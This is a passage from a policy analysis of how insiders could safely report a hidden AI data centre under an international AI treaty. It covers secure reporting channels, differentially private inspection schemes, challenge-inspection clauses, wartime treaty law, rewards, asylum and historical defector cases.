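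Insiders need to be interviewed in private. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. That could protect an ordinary employee from bullying, but a whistleblower could not speak freely in front of her government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and reporting channels that are "robust to intense state surveillance". They rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. That seems optimistic for a channel this secure, since setting up a secured building in a rival's territory requires the rival's permission.

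### What the message gives away, and to whom

The details in a report can identify its author. If three people know that the warehouse holds 4,312 chips, a report with that number has three possible authors. A security officer who suspects a leak can also tell each employee a slightly different number and see which one gets reported. Writing "several thousand" is safer, and giving only the address is safer still, but a vague report gives inspectors less to check.

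Beri and Baker recommend that whistleblowers be able to report through a lawyer or an anonymous online platform. A lawyer could remove revealing details and pass on questions without naming the client. The engineer would need a lawyer her government could not search or threaten, which in wartime probably means one in another country. She would still need a way to reach that lawyer without her government noticing.

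Recipients make mistakes as well. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a secret report to the news site The Intercept. Its journalists showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Investigators found that six people had printed the document, and that only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

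A traitor among the recipients is a worse danger. From 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold the names of the agency's Soviet informants to Moscow, which executed at least ten of them. If the verifier is a rival government, the engineer depends on nobody there doing the same. International inspectorates recruit from many countries, and some of their staff may remain loyal to intelligence services at home.

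*Article X* of an earlier draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to limit this danger by requiring secure, confidential reporting channels that can also be anonymous. Officials may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and unauthorised disclosure breaches the treaty. Such a rule allows leaks to be punished, but a whistleblower is best protected if the verifier never learns her name.

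An anonymous reporter needs to know whether the message arrived, because sending it again adds risk. In 1939, Hans Ferdinand Mayer asked the BBC to confirm receipt by changing the opening words of a broadcast. Anyone could hear the reply, so it did not identify him. A verifier could similarly print agreed code words in a daily bulletin. This method is safe only where people are allowed to receive foreign news, but Germany had made listening to foreign stations a crime two months before Mayer wrote.

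Recipients also now have more reason to doubt anonymous messages. Mulligan argues that AI-made fakes should lead people to trust anything electronic less than a conversation in person. But he also describes most people who walk into a CIA station to offer secrets as "deranged, fabricators, dangles, or otherwise unhelpful" (a dangle is bait sent by a rival service). The engineer would be more believable in person, but also much easier for the state to photograph on the way in.

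### How random inspections could protect a reporter

If the inspectors drive to the warehouse a week after her visit to the secured building, even the best reporting channel has not protected her, because the government will ask who knew the address. If they walk straight to the east hall, it will ask who worked there. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, treat this as the mathematical problem of how strongly inspectors can respond to reports without revealing that a particular person made one.

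In Richter and Kusner's model, an auditor receives confidential reports about a fixed list of organisations and picks one to inspect in each round. After an inspection, earlier reports about that organisation no longer count. The adversary is the inspected organisation, which knows exactly how the auditor chooses and sees every choice. Richter and Kusner even assume that it knows about all the other reports, so it only has to work out whether one particular report exists.

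They protect the reporter with a form of differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change what outsiders see. Under (0, δ)-differential privacy, every possible pattern of inspections must satisfy

chance of the pattern with her report ≤ chance without it + δ,

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. The general standard also multiplies the chance on the right by a factor, and the zero means that this factor is 1. If δ is 0, her report has no effect on the inspections at all. If δ is 1, they can reveal it completely.

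This limits how much the state can learn by watching. Let π be the probability it gives to her having reported before it sees any inspections. If π is less than a half, its best blind guess is that she did not, which is right with probability 1 − π. A rule that sometimes accuses her improves on this by

π × (chance of accusing her if she reported) − (1 − π) × (chance of accusing her if she did not).

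Because 1 − π is at least as large as π, the improvement is at most π times the difference between those two chances, and the privacy condition keeps that difference below δ. When π is more than a half, the same reasoning applies with 1 − π in place of π. The state's gain is therefore never more than δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and the state starts out undecided, watching the inspections can raise its chance of being right from 50% to at most 55%.

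However, this is an average, so a scheme that exposed her with certainty one time in ten and otherwise revealed nothing would also meet the condition with δ = 0.1. The guarantee also assumes that the state cares about being right. A government that detains thousands of people in a spy scare may act on less than 55% confidence.

The obvious way to meet the condition is to randomise. Most of the time the auditor ignores the reports and picks an organisation at random, and the rest of the time it picks the one with the most reports. Suppose there are ten declared sites. With no reports, each has a 10% chance of inspection. When δ is 0.1, a single report may raise one site's chance to 20% at most. If the auditor chooses randomly a share p of the time, the reported site's chance is

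p × 10% + (1 − p) × 100%,

and this stays at or below 20% only if p is at least 89%. The auditor then misses the most-reported site at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it ignored the reports completely. Fifty reports about the same site would not help, because the auditor follows them no more often than it follows one. Richter and Kusner prove that this kind of randomisation can never beat pure chance by more than δ, however many rounds there are. The setting they can prove safe for any number of rounds gives an error of about 89%.

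### Counting reports with noise

In their own method, the auditor keeps a running count of reports for each site, adds random noise to every count and inspects the site with the highest result. That site's count then resets to zero. An observer could average out the noise if it were fresh in every round, so the method links the noise from one round to the next in a way that keeps the total noise small. The amount needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. A site with many reports therefore still stands out, even though the noise hides any single report.

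At δ = 0.1, the noise on a site that has gone 100 rounds without a visit has a standard deviation of about ten reports. The table applies that noise to ten sites, nine of which have no reports.

| Reports about the tenth site | Chance of picking it, simple randomisation | Chance of picking it, noisy counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% at most | 12% |
| 16 | 20% at most | 54% |
| 32 | 20% at most | 93% |

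Richter and Kusner's simulations show the same pattern for lists of 5 to 200 organisations. They also simulated 1,000 rounds with 50 organisations, one of which attracted an average of one report per round and the others 0.2 each. An auditor using noisy counts did almost as well as one who followed the reports, measured by how many fewer reports each dealt with than the best available choice would have. Simple randomisation did much worse. The researchers had set it to follow the reports only about once in 9,500 choices, which is stricter than their theory requires, but the looser setting the theory allows would still follow them only about once in 500.

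The simulated auditor received nearly 11 reports per round, whereas a covert AI programme might produce one in ten years. Under the definition of protection, an insider's single report must not change the chance of any outcome, including a visit to the warehouse, by more than δ. If δ is small, she is well protected, but the inspectors will probably do nothing. No method can avoid this trade-off as long as the state sees every inspection and knows how the inspectors choose.

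Reporting again would weaken that protection. Three reports triple the limit, so the state's gain could reach 15 percentage points. She might well be tempted to do so, because under a random scheme usually nothing happens after a true report.

Richter and Kusner also acknowledge that the method assumes an auditor who keeps the counts secret, and that they had no data from real inspections to test it on. They say the method does not help if access logs show who opened a file, or if the state has other information about the reporter.

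### A warehouse that nobody declared

Richter and Kusner's auditor chooses from a list of declared data centres that doesn't include the warehouse. Without her report, the chance of an inspection there is close to zero, however many random visits the inspectors make. If the inspectors always acted on a report about an unlisted building, δ would be close to 1, and the government could infer from their arrival that somebody had talked. To keep δ at 0.1, they would have to ignore nine such reports out of ten.

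The inspectors could put ordinary buildings on the list. Suppose 200 warehouses and factories in the country use enough electricity to run a forbidden data centre, and the inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. The engineer's building then has a 10% chance of a visit without a report, and a report could raise it to 20%. If a report made a visit certain, δ, the increase in the chance of a visit, would be 0.9, and a government that started out undecided could judge correctly 95% of the time whether she had reported. A wide list helps to hide her report but does little to help the inspectors find the site. If they could visit all 200 buildings every year, they would find it without her.

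In practice the government knows less than Richter and Kusner assume, which helps the engineer. It cannot be sure what foreign satellites have photographed, which suppliers have talked or whose telephones a rival is tapping. Inspectors can use her report to guide checks the government does not see, such as studying satellite images or customs records, and visit the site only once those checks have found something. In the Second World War, when codebreakers had located an enemy convoy, the British often let its crew see a reconnaissance plane before the attack, so that the crew would think the plane had found them. Finding other evidence first could likewise give the engineer the plausible deniability that the mathematics cannot. But this takes time, and the training run may finish before the inspectors visit.

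Inspectors can also avoid exposing her once they arrive. If they search every room and ask the same questions at every site, their route through the building does not reveal what she told them.

### Twenty challenge inspections a year

The draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute require council approval to inspect a suspected site, rather than selecting sites at random. Under *Article X*, a majority of an executive council of member states must approve each challenge inspection. The inspected state must then give access within 24 hours, and inspectors can visit its territory at most 20 times a year unless the council changes the limit. In the later draft by Scher and colleagues, the council must approve by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

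A vote endangers the source because council members will want to know why they should approve the inspection. *Article X* does not exclude the inspected state from the vote. If that state sits on the council, it may learn the address and some of the evidence before the 24 hours begin. The enemy will also learn the address if it has a seat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article handles the vote better. An inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in that decision. But the request has to include all appropriate information behind the suspicion, and the head of the inspectorate forwards it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team lands. An accusing state that relied on the engineer would have to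 decide how much of her story to include, knowing that her own government will read it. The final report goes to every member.

The international search warrants Scher suggests would involve fewer people. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could hear the evidence privately and approve a search without telling a council of governments where the evidence came from. A treaty could also let the inspectorate choose some of its 20 sites itself and never explain any of its choices, so that a visit without a stated reason would be normal.

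A day's notice may also be enough to hide the evidence. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit in one large lorry. *Article X* accounts for this by letting officials watch the site during the 24 hours and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. But the officials have to be nearby when the 24 hours begin, and the inspected state must have approved the team in advance. In a war, it could find reasons to reject nearly everyone.

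The checks at the gate might also help an insider. If officials stop every worker who leaves and spend the same few minutes with each, the engineer could confirm what is inside without approaching anyone. She would need to speak where her employer can't hear, which the article does not guarantee.

Decoy visits count toward the limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. If the inspectors visited four innocent warehouses for every real suspect, they could follow up only four reports a year. That may be enough for reports from insiders, which are likely to be rare, but the 20 visits also have to cover suspicions based on satellite images or intelligence.

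### What would still work in a war

Most of these channels depend on the inspected state's consent. A government at war with the verifier's country will close the secured building or stop sending people to it. It is less likely to break off relations with every neutral state, because it needs some of them for trade and to pass messages to the enemy.

A neutral embassy could therefore receive reports for the verifier, ideally under an arrangement the treaty members made in peacetime. Police can watch its entrance, but a busy visa office gives hundreds of people an ordinary reason to go in. The engineer would be safest if she had a real errand there and stayed about as long as everyone else. The embassy's diplomats would also be at risk, since the host government could expel them for collecting military secrets.

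States at war sometimes appoint a protecting power, a neutral country that looks after one side's interests in the other's territory. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980. Under the Third Geneva Convention, representatives of protecting powers may visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses. By joining the convention, almost every state has accepted that neutral officials may hold private conversations on its territory during a war. But those prisoners are enemy soldiers, and a government will be much less willing to allow such conversations with its own weapons staff. Protecting powers have also become rare in wars since 1949, and their staff may leave if bombing starts. Switzerland temporarily closed its embassy in Tehran during the war of June 2025.

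People who are already abroad are easier to reach. A government at war still needs buyers, diplomats and company representatives in neutral countries, and some of them will know what the warehouse ordered. They can meet the verifier without crossing a border, though the state can recall them or threaten their families. *Article X* would oblige members to offer whistleblowers asylum, issue them safe-conduct papers and arrange their transit. Those papers would help the engineer only after she had got past her own country's border guards.

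Employees of foreign suppliers may be the best remaining source. Someone at a chiller manufacturer in a neutral country might know that a refrigerated warehouse has bought far more cooling than frozen food requires. That employee owes no allegiance to the state at war and can send an email from home. A customs officer or a shipping clerk might have similar information. These people would see less if the state were under sanctions or made its own equipment.

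If no channel is safe, the engineer can wait. Fritz Reiche carried his warning out of Germany in his head, and she could memorise an address, some dates and a rough chip count. A written note would be more precise, but it would be enough to convict her if the police found it. Ken Alibek told the Americans what he knew only after the Soviet state had collapsed, but inspectors could still use it to plan their visits. A report that arrives after the war could show inspectors where the chips went and who approved the project, though it would come too late to stop the training run.

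## Could treaty protection, rewards and asylum persuade insiders to report?

The address the engineer remembers is useful only if she reports it, and so far she has little reason to. A treaty could make her report legal, pay her for it or offer her family asylum. Supporters of nuclear disarmament proposed all three measures decades ago, and AI treaty drafters have borrowed from them.

### Reporting as a citizen's duty

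The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that civil society could help verify compliance with a nuclear treaty, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton workshop. In the late 1950s Seymour Melman, an engineer at Columbia University, and Lewis Bohn, an analyst at RAND, independently worked out a fuller plan, known as "inspection by the people". Citizens would report violations, including their own government's, to an international authority. Bohn wanted every member state to make it a crime to hide a violation from that authority. A government that failed to publicise this law would commit a major breach of the treaty.

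Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944 and kept its secrets, revived the plan after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993). He argued that reporting a hidden bomb should be every citizen's right and duty, under national law as well as the treaty. He used the term "societal verification" for checks that involve the whole community and not only teams of specialists. For other weapons, he wrote, people generally accept inspections that are 90% to 95% effective. That is not good enough for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, because a state with even a few hidden bombs could blackmail the rest.

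The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft by lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners that the United Nations circulated in 2008, would make Rotblat's duty a legal obligation. The German judges who convicted Walter Oehme reasoned that a treaty binds states but not individuals. The model convention removes that argument by requiring "persons" to report violations, and it puts this duty above secrecy laws and employment contracts. No state may arrest, prosecute or try someone for reporting in good faith. If a national decision goes against informants because of what they reported, they can appeal to the treaty's own agency, whose decision is final.

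A duty to report gives the engineer an excuse, since she can say the law left her no choice, but it also makes everyone who hesitates an offender. If 3,000 people know about a network of hidden sites, nearly all of them are breaking the law, and anyone who comes forward after two years also confesses to two years of silence. The model convention partly deals with this by letting the agency spare people who admit their own violation before the agency learns of it from another source. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels, where each member has to worry that another will confess first. This costs no money and might persuade the people who built the forbidden model to report. But it works only on people who expect to face a court that enforces the treaty, and in wartime those are mostly people who expect their government to lose.

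The evidence that citizens would report is old and rather weak. A 1958 poll in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, France and India found large majorities in favour of the plan, and at least half of respondents said they would report secret weapons work. Scientists and engineers were keener than everyone else, at 84% against 69%. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noted that the question was about "someone" in the country making forbidden weapons, so many people may have pictured a criminal rather than their own government. Portnoy also doubted that a legal duty to report would achieve much, because people who face contradictory orders from their government tend to do nothing.

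Governments can also easily promise to let citizens report violations without following through. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, and Khrushchev solemnly accepted. The Soviet government later kept even the text of its ban on biological weapons out of *Pravda*. During the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who report violations, but the negotiators did not agree to it, even though no nuclear-armed state took part.

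More recent versions of the idea rely on technology. Bansak (2012) described proposals to use mobile phone sensors and computer analysis of social media, but was not completely optimistic about them. A phone cannot detect what a chip is computing, so an AI treaty would still depend on people who work in the building that houses the chips.

### The clauses in the draft AI treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives insiders a right to report but no duty to do so. It protects anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It lists employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, and also covers relatives and close associates who help the insider or are in danger because of the report. The engineer would qualify even if she had seen only the preparations for a training run.

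Member states would have to prevent almost every kind of retaliation against an insider who reports, including dismissal, blacklisting, criminal charges, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. A non-disclosure agreement could not stop her from reporting. As in *Article X*, she and her family would also get asylum, safe-conduct papers and help with the journey. Scher and colleagues wrote these clauses to fill a gap in nuclear inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect an informant whose own government retaliates.

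The draft protects reports made to "the coalition or a Party", meaning any member state. In peacetime this lets an insider choose a recipient she trusts. In a war one of those members may be the enemy, and the draft would then bar her government from punishing her for sending the location of a military site to the enemy's intelligence service, which no government is likely to accept. Limiting wartime protection to reports made to the international body would cover fewer people, but governments might be more willing to honour it.

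The confidentiality rules also conflict. The treaty's technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An American or Chinese engineer's report would reach the government she was accusing, along with any detail that might identify her. Scher and colleagues presumably meant the protection of identities to come first, but the draft does not say so. The earlier *Article X* is safer in this respect because it has nearly the same whistleblower clauses without the rule about passing everything on.

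Under both drafts, mistreating a whistleblower is a breach of the treaty. Under the later draft, the executive council can respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But a government with a hidden data centre already risks these penalties if anyone finds the site. Imprisoning an engineer who tries to report it adds little to that risk and may keep the site secret.

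Portnoy was more hopeful, because evidence that a government was silencing informants would itself suggest a violation. Such evidence might be useful in a country that rarely tries anyone for treason, but Russian courts convicted hundreds of people on such charges in 2025, so inspectors would learn nothing from one more secret trial there.

The draft also promises whistleblowers "incentives" but does not say what they are. Scher and colleagues mention money as a possible addition, but warn that it "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government asking its parliament to ratify such a treaty would have to explain why foreigners could pay its engineers for military secrets.

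### Would the clauses still apply in a war?

Caflisch explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the 1969 Vienna Convention, the main treaty about treaties, mentions armed conflict but does not settle how it affects treaties. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 18 draft articles on the question. They do not bind states, but lawyers would probably start with them. According to the legal scholar Zrilič, the traditional view was that war automatically ended treaties, whereas the 2011 articles presume that most survive.

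The *Draft Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* make a state's right to end or suspend a treaty depend on factors such as the treaty's purpose, the number of members, and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue during war, including treaties on the laws of war and human rights and the founding treaties of international organisations, but not arms control treaties. A lawyer for the engineer could argue that the part of an AI treaty that creates the inspectorate belongs on the list, but a training cap looks much more like arms control.

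The articles also let a state acting in self-defence suspend a treaty that is incompatible with that defence, but an aggressor may not do so if it would benefit. Since both sides usually say they are defending themselves, the engineer's government could declare that the cap prevents it from protecting its cities.

Drafters can reduce the uncertainty, because a treaty's own provisions on wartime take priority. They could state that the whistleblower clauses continue during any armed conflict, even if members suspend the cap. They would also have to plan for withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member leave with 90 days' notice when extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. In that time, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete at least three training runs at the strictest proposed cap, and about seven at the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume. The treaty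 should therefore keep protecting anyone who reports a violation committed before the withdrawal took effect.

Even the best treaty wording would probably not stop a wartime court from applying its country's secrecy law. But a neutral member state that had promised asylum to whistleblowers would still owe it to the engineer, whatever her government did, and a new government might use the treaty to overturn her conviction after the war.

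### Would open societies leak more?

A democratic government might worry that citizen reporting would expose its own violations while a dictatorship's stayed hidden. Rotblat was not sure about the general view that reporting would probably not work in countries with little respect for individual freedom. He argued that if Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, refused to join a nuclear ban, other states would assume that it wanted a bomb and cut off its trade. If it joined, it would have to accept offices where citizens could report, and inspectors would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

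This argument is weak where it relies on people daring to walk into the office. Portnoy cites writers who thought that a dictatorship would produce more informants than a democracy because more of its people would resent it. He adds that the Soviet Union had a strong tradition of citizens helping to enforce the law. But such citizens may be just as ready to report the engineer to the police, as the tips to the Iranian police in June 2025 suggest.

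The evidence is mixed on whether insiders disclose more in open societies. The Soviet Biopreparat programme had one decisive defector in fifteen years, whereas the open AI industry produced 16 anonymous disclosures about safety in a single year. But the Manhattan Project, run by a democracy, leaked badly to Soviet spies, not to Congress or the press. The main difference may be that insiders in open societies are more likely to leak to the public.

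Suppose 100 in every million staff leak each year in an open country and 10 in every million in a closed one. If each country runs a covert programme with 500 staff for three years, the chance of a leak is about 14% in the open country and 1.5% in the closed one. These rates are guesses, but a gap that large could be a serious obstacle in a debate about ratifying the treaty. It matters less to a government that intends to comply, whose main risks are false reports and the loss of legitimate secrets. A war would narrow the gap, because open societies censor the press and prosecute leakers more readily then.

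Portnoy thought that people would be most likely to report violations if they saw that the treaty served their country and themselves. This seems right for open and closed societies alike. That belief is also what a war is most likely to destroy, since an engineer's neighbours may think that the illegal model is keeping them alive.

### How much would money help?

Beri and Baker studied motives, anonymity and retaliation in 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. They used several sources for every case to avoid relying only on the whistleblower's own account. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, 33% held a grudge and 27% had some financial motive. Money could have been the sole reason in only one case.

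These figures probably understate what money could do, because only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also contains nobody who noticed wrongdoing and stayed silent, so it cannot show how many people with moral doubts act on them. An engineer who risks execution might need a stronger motive than an accountant who risks her job, or might not be persuaded by any amount of money.

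The sample is more informative about what holds people back. Between 43% and 83% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act on their report. The ranges are wide because the sources often did not cover these concerns. The doubt about action is a problem for schemes that hide a reporter by inspecting at random. If inspectors ignore nine out of ten reports to protect the people who made them, insiders will learn that reporting rarely leads to anything.

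Beri and Baker recommend a reward scheme like that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips but paid only 47 people. Scher, who also suggests the scheme as a model for an AI treaty, says the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

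The SEC can afford such rewards because guilty companies pay the fines. AI treaty violations produce no such income, since no court can fine a major power and collect the money. In *The Voice of the Dolphins*, Szilard's 1961 story about disarmament, the accused government pays the informant $1 million tax-free and gets it back if the information is wrong. A government that had just hidden a data centre would be unlikely to pay, especially during a war.

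Members could instead pay into a reward fund before any violation happened. The chips in a site with 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, so a $10 million reward would be small compared with what it exposed. But Beri and Baker point out that a reward larger than the penalty invites collusion, because the violator and the informant can share the profit. Under the Scher draft, a cluster of 17 H100s is illegal outside a monitored site and costs about $530,000. If the fund paid $1 million for exposing any illegal cluster, two friends could build one, have the first report the second, and still make money if the only punishment was a modest fine. The reward should therefore grow with the size of the site.

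Paying the engineer while she still lives in her own country would also be dangerous. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who spied for the CIA from 1979, received large amounts of cash that he could hardly spend without attracting attention. In 1983 he feared a security investigation and burned money. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1986. A fund could hold the money abroad until the engineer escaped or the war ended, but she would have to trust people she had never met to pay her years later.

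Money can also damage her defence, because a court is less likely to believe that she was upholding a treaty her country signed if she has a reward in a foreign bank account. Rotblat thought that reporting should come from a moral obligation, and that rewards might encourage false reports. Economists also worry that payment weakens people's moral motives, though Beri and Baker found the experimental evidence contradictory and concluded that rewards do more good than harm. Whether a reward would help the engineer more than it harms her may depend on whether she can leave the country.

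### States already pay for secrets

An international reward fund would have to compete with governments that recruit informants and governments that pay citizens to catch them.

| Scheme | What it rewards | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department, Rewards for Justice | Information on terrorism, foreign hacking and some other threats | More than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984 |
| China's Ministry of State Security, 2022 rules | Reports of spying and other threats to national security | More than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for the most valuable |
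| Ukraine, 2022 law | Russian military equipment handed over by its crew | Up to $1 million for a combat aircraft |

In May 2025 the CIA published two videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to contact it. They showed fictional party members who feared for their families as their colleagues disappeared in purges. The videos offered security more than wealth, which fits Beri and Baker's finding that money is rarely the only motive. The agency had already published instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean for contacting it over Tor.

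China, by contrast, pays people to report insiders like the engineer. A colleague who noticed her counting racks could earn several months' wages by reporting her, without taking any risk or leaving the country. She would receive a foreign reward only if she succeeded. The city of Beijing introduced its own scheme in 2017, with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan.

Wartime rewards have a mixed record. In 1953, during the Korean War, the United States offered $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, landed one near Seoul that September, two months after the armistice. He received the money but said he had not heard of the offer when he defected.

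Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian helicopter pilot, knew about Ukraine's rewards for defectors. In August 2023 he flew his aircraft across the front line, and Ukraine promised him $500,000. Ukrainian intelligence said it had moved his family out of Russia first. Kuzminov later settled in Spain under another identity, and gunmen killed him there in February 2024. His case suggests that money and a safe exit for relatives can persuade someone to defect during a war. It also shows that a host country may be able to do little to protect a defector afterwards. But Kuzminov brought the enemy a valuable aircraft, so his case is weaker evidence about people who only want to report a treaty violation.

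### Getting the family out

AI researchers already face travel restrictions in peacetime. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed over their passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Chinese law allows such bans on anyone whose departure might harm national security. Russia can bar people who have had access to its most important secrets from travelling abroad for five years, and in some cases ten.

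Wartime exit restrictions cover many more people. Since February 2022, Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from leaving the country. A woman in the engineer's position might be exempt from such a ban, but not from one based on her access to a secret site.

Concern for relatives often holds people back more than a border does. A Soviet law of 1934 exiled the adult relatives of soldiers who fled abroad, even if they had known nothing about the plan. In 2018 China prevented two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from going home, apparently to make their father return and face fraud charges. It let them leave in 2021. The clause in the Scher draft covers family and close associates but sets no limit on their number. If the engineer has a husband, two children, four living parents and parents-in-law, and a sister with a family of four, she needs places for 12 people. Somebody will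 notice if they all apply for exit permits in the same month.

Those who do get out need a legal right to stay somewhere. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion. Fear of prosecution for an ordinary crime is not enough, and the engineer's government would call her disclosure an ordinary crime. She could reply that exposing a government's wrongdoing is a political act. A US appeals court accepted a similar argument about corruption in *Grava v. INS* (2000), but courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend the convention, or add an agreement to it, so that AI whistleblowing clearly qualifies.

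Another of their suggestions would make this harder. In a footnote, they propose that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Refugee Convention excludes anyone seriously suspected of such a crime. The people who built a forbidden model know the most about it, so the best witnesses could lose their protection on arrival. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported. The treaty would need an exemption for people who confess, like the one in the model convention.

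American law offers more direct routes. A 1949 act lets the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, including defectors' immediate families, and in 1992 Congress authorised up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants in criminal and terrorism cases. These schemes admit people because they are useful to the host government, which might expect the engineer to reveal much more than the site's address.

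Most extradition treaties exclude political offences, of which treason and espionage are the standard examples, and this reduces the danger of extradition. But a government can add a charge such as theft, as the United States did with Edward Snowden in 2013. The United States also cancelled Snowden's passport, which left him stuck in a Moscow airport for more than a month. He asked about 20 countries for asylum, and several answered that he would have to reach their territory before he could apply. When Bolivia's president flew home from Moscow that July, several European governments blocked his plane because they suspected that Snowden was on board.

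If all of those countries had accepted the transit clause in the Scher draft, Snowden might have reached a country of his choice. The clause would work better if insiders could apply for asylum at any member's embassy. The model convention goes further by giving informants a right to asylum in every other member state, which would make it harder for a powerful government to pressure one small host.

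The enemy might also intern the engineer if she reached its territory. In 1940 Britain interned thousands of German refugees, including Klaus Fuchs, although many had fled the Nazis. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, states should not treat refugees as enemies solely because of their nationality if no government protects them. A cautious security service could still hold her for months while it questioned her.

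### Chang Hsien-yi and the Iraqi scientists

Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy institute, which was secretly working towards a bomb in the 1980s despite Taiwan's promise not to build one. He had been giving information to the CIA for several years when it arranged for him to leave in January 1988. His wife took their three children to Japan, supposedly for a holiday, and Chang flew out the next day on a false passport. In Tokyo a stranger gave his wife a letter in which Chang told her they were not going home.

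Chang later said he took no documents because the Americans already had evidence and needed someone to confirm it. The United States sent specialists to Taiwan within days and made the government close a research reactor and dismantle the equipment for extracting plutonium. It could do this because Taiwan depended on American weapons and nuclear fuel. Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest, but he was safe in America with his family, and the warrant expired in 2000.

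The UN tried a more open approach in Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Iraq accepted the resolution under threat of an American invasion. On paper, the inspectors had nearly everything that the drafters of an AI treaty now want.

No interviews took place abroad. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, said they would not abduct anyone and were not a defection agency. He reported in March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq, and only ten had accepted on its terms. Many wanted an Iraqi official present or a tape recording, which they could use to prove they had said nothing disloyal. The US Senate passed a bill to give visas to Iraqi weapons scientists and their families, but it never became law.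 The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

Investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in 1991, so most of these scientists probably had no hidden weapons to reveal. The offer was still dangerous, because Saddam's government would have seen anyone who agreed to talk abroad as someone who might have something to say, and would have punished the relatives they left behind. An AI inspectorate that invited the engineer abroad by name would put her in the same danger. Inviting hundreds of people, choosing most of them at random and making attendance compulsory would be less dangerous, but a state at war is unlikely to let hundreds of weapons staff travel.

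Chang's escape worked partly because Taiwan's government did not know about the offer. It also required a secret relationship built up over years, false papers and an intelligence service willing to break another country's laws. An international inspectorate could not do any of this without confirming the accusations that Iran has made against the IAEA. Only a national intelligence service can therefore credibly promise to bring out a whole family, and an insider's own courts would regard her as a recruited spy if she accepted. Escape would also be harder in wartime, because the engineer's family would need permission even to go on holiday, whereas Chang's family left on ordinary tickets in peacetime.

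## How can an insider's report be checked before anyone acts on it?

Offering money and asylum might persuade an engineer to report a secret warehouse, but it could also persuade someone else to invent one. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. That would protect the reward fund, but the verifier would still have to decide how seriously to take a report before anyone has confirmed it.

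Governments have ignored accurate insider reports and believed false ones. In 1995 a senior Iraqi defector said that his country had destroyed its forbidden weapons, and few people took notice. A few years later an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany made up an Iraqi weapons programme, and his story became part of the American case for invading Iraq.

### Hussein Kamel

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, carried out inspections with the IAEA. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had been in charge of developing and making the banned weapons. He fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

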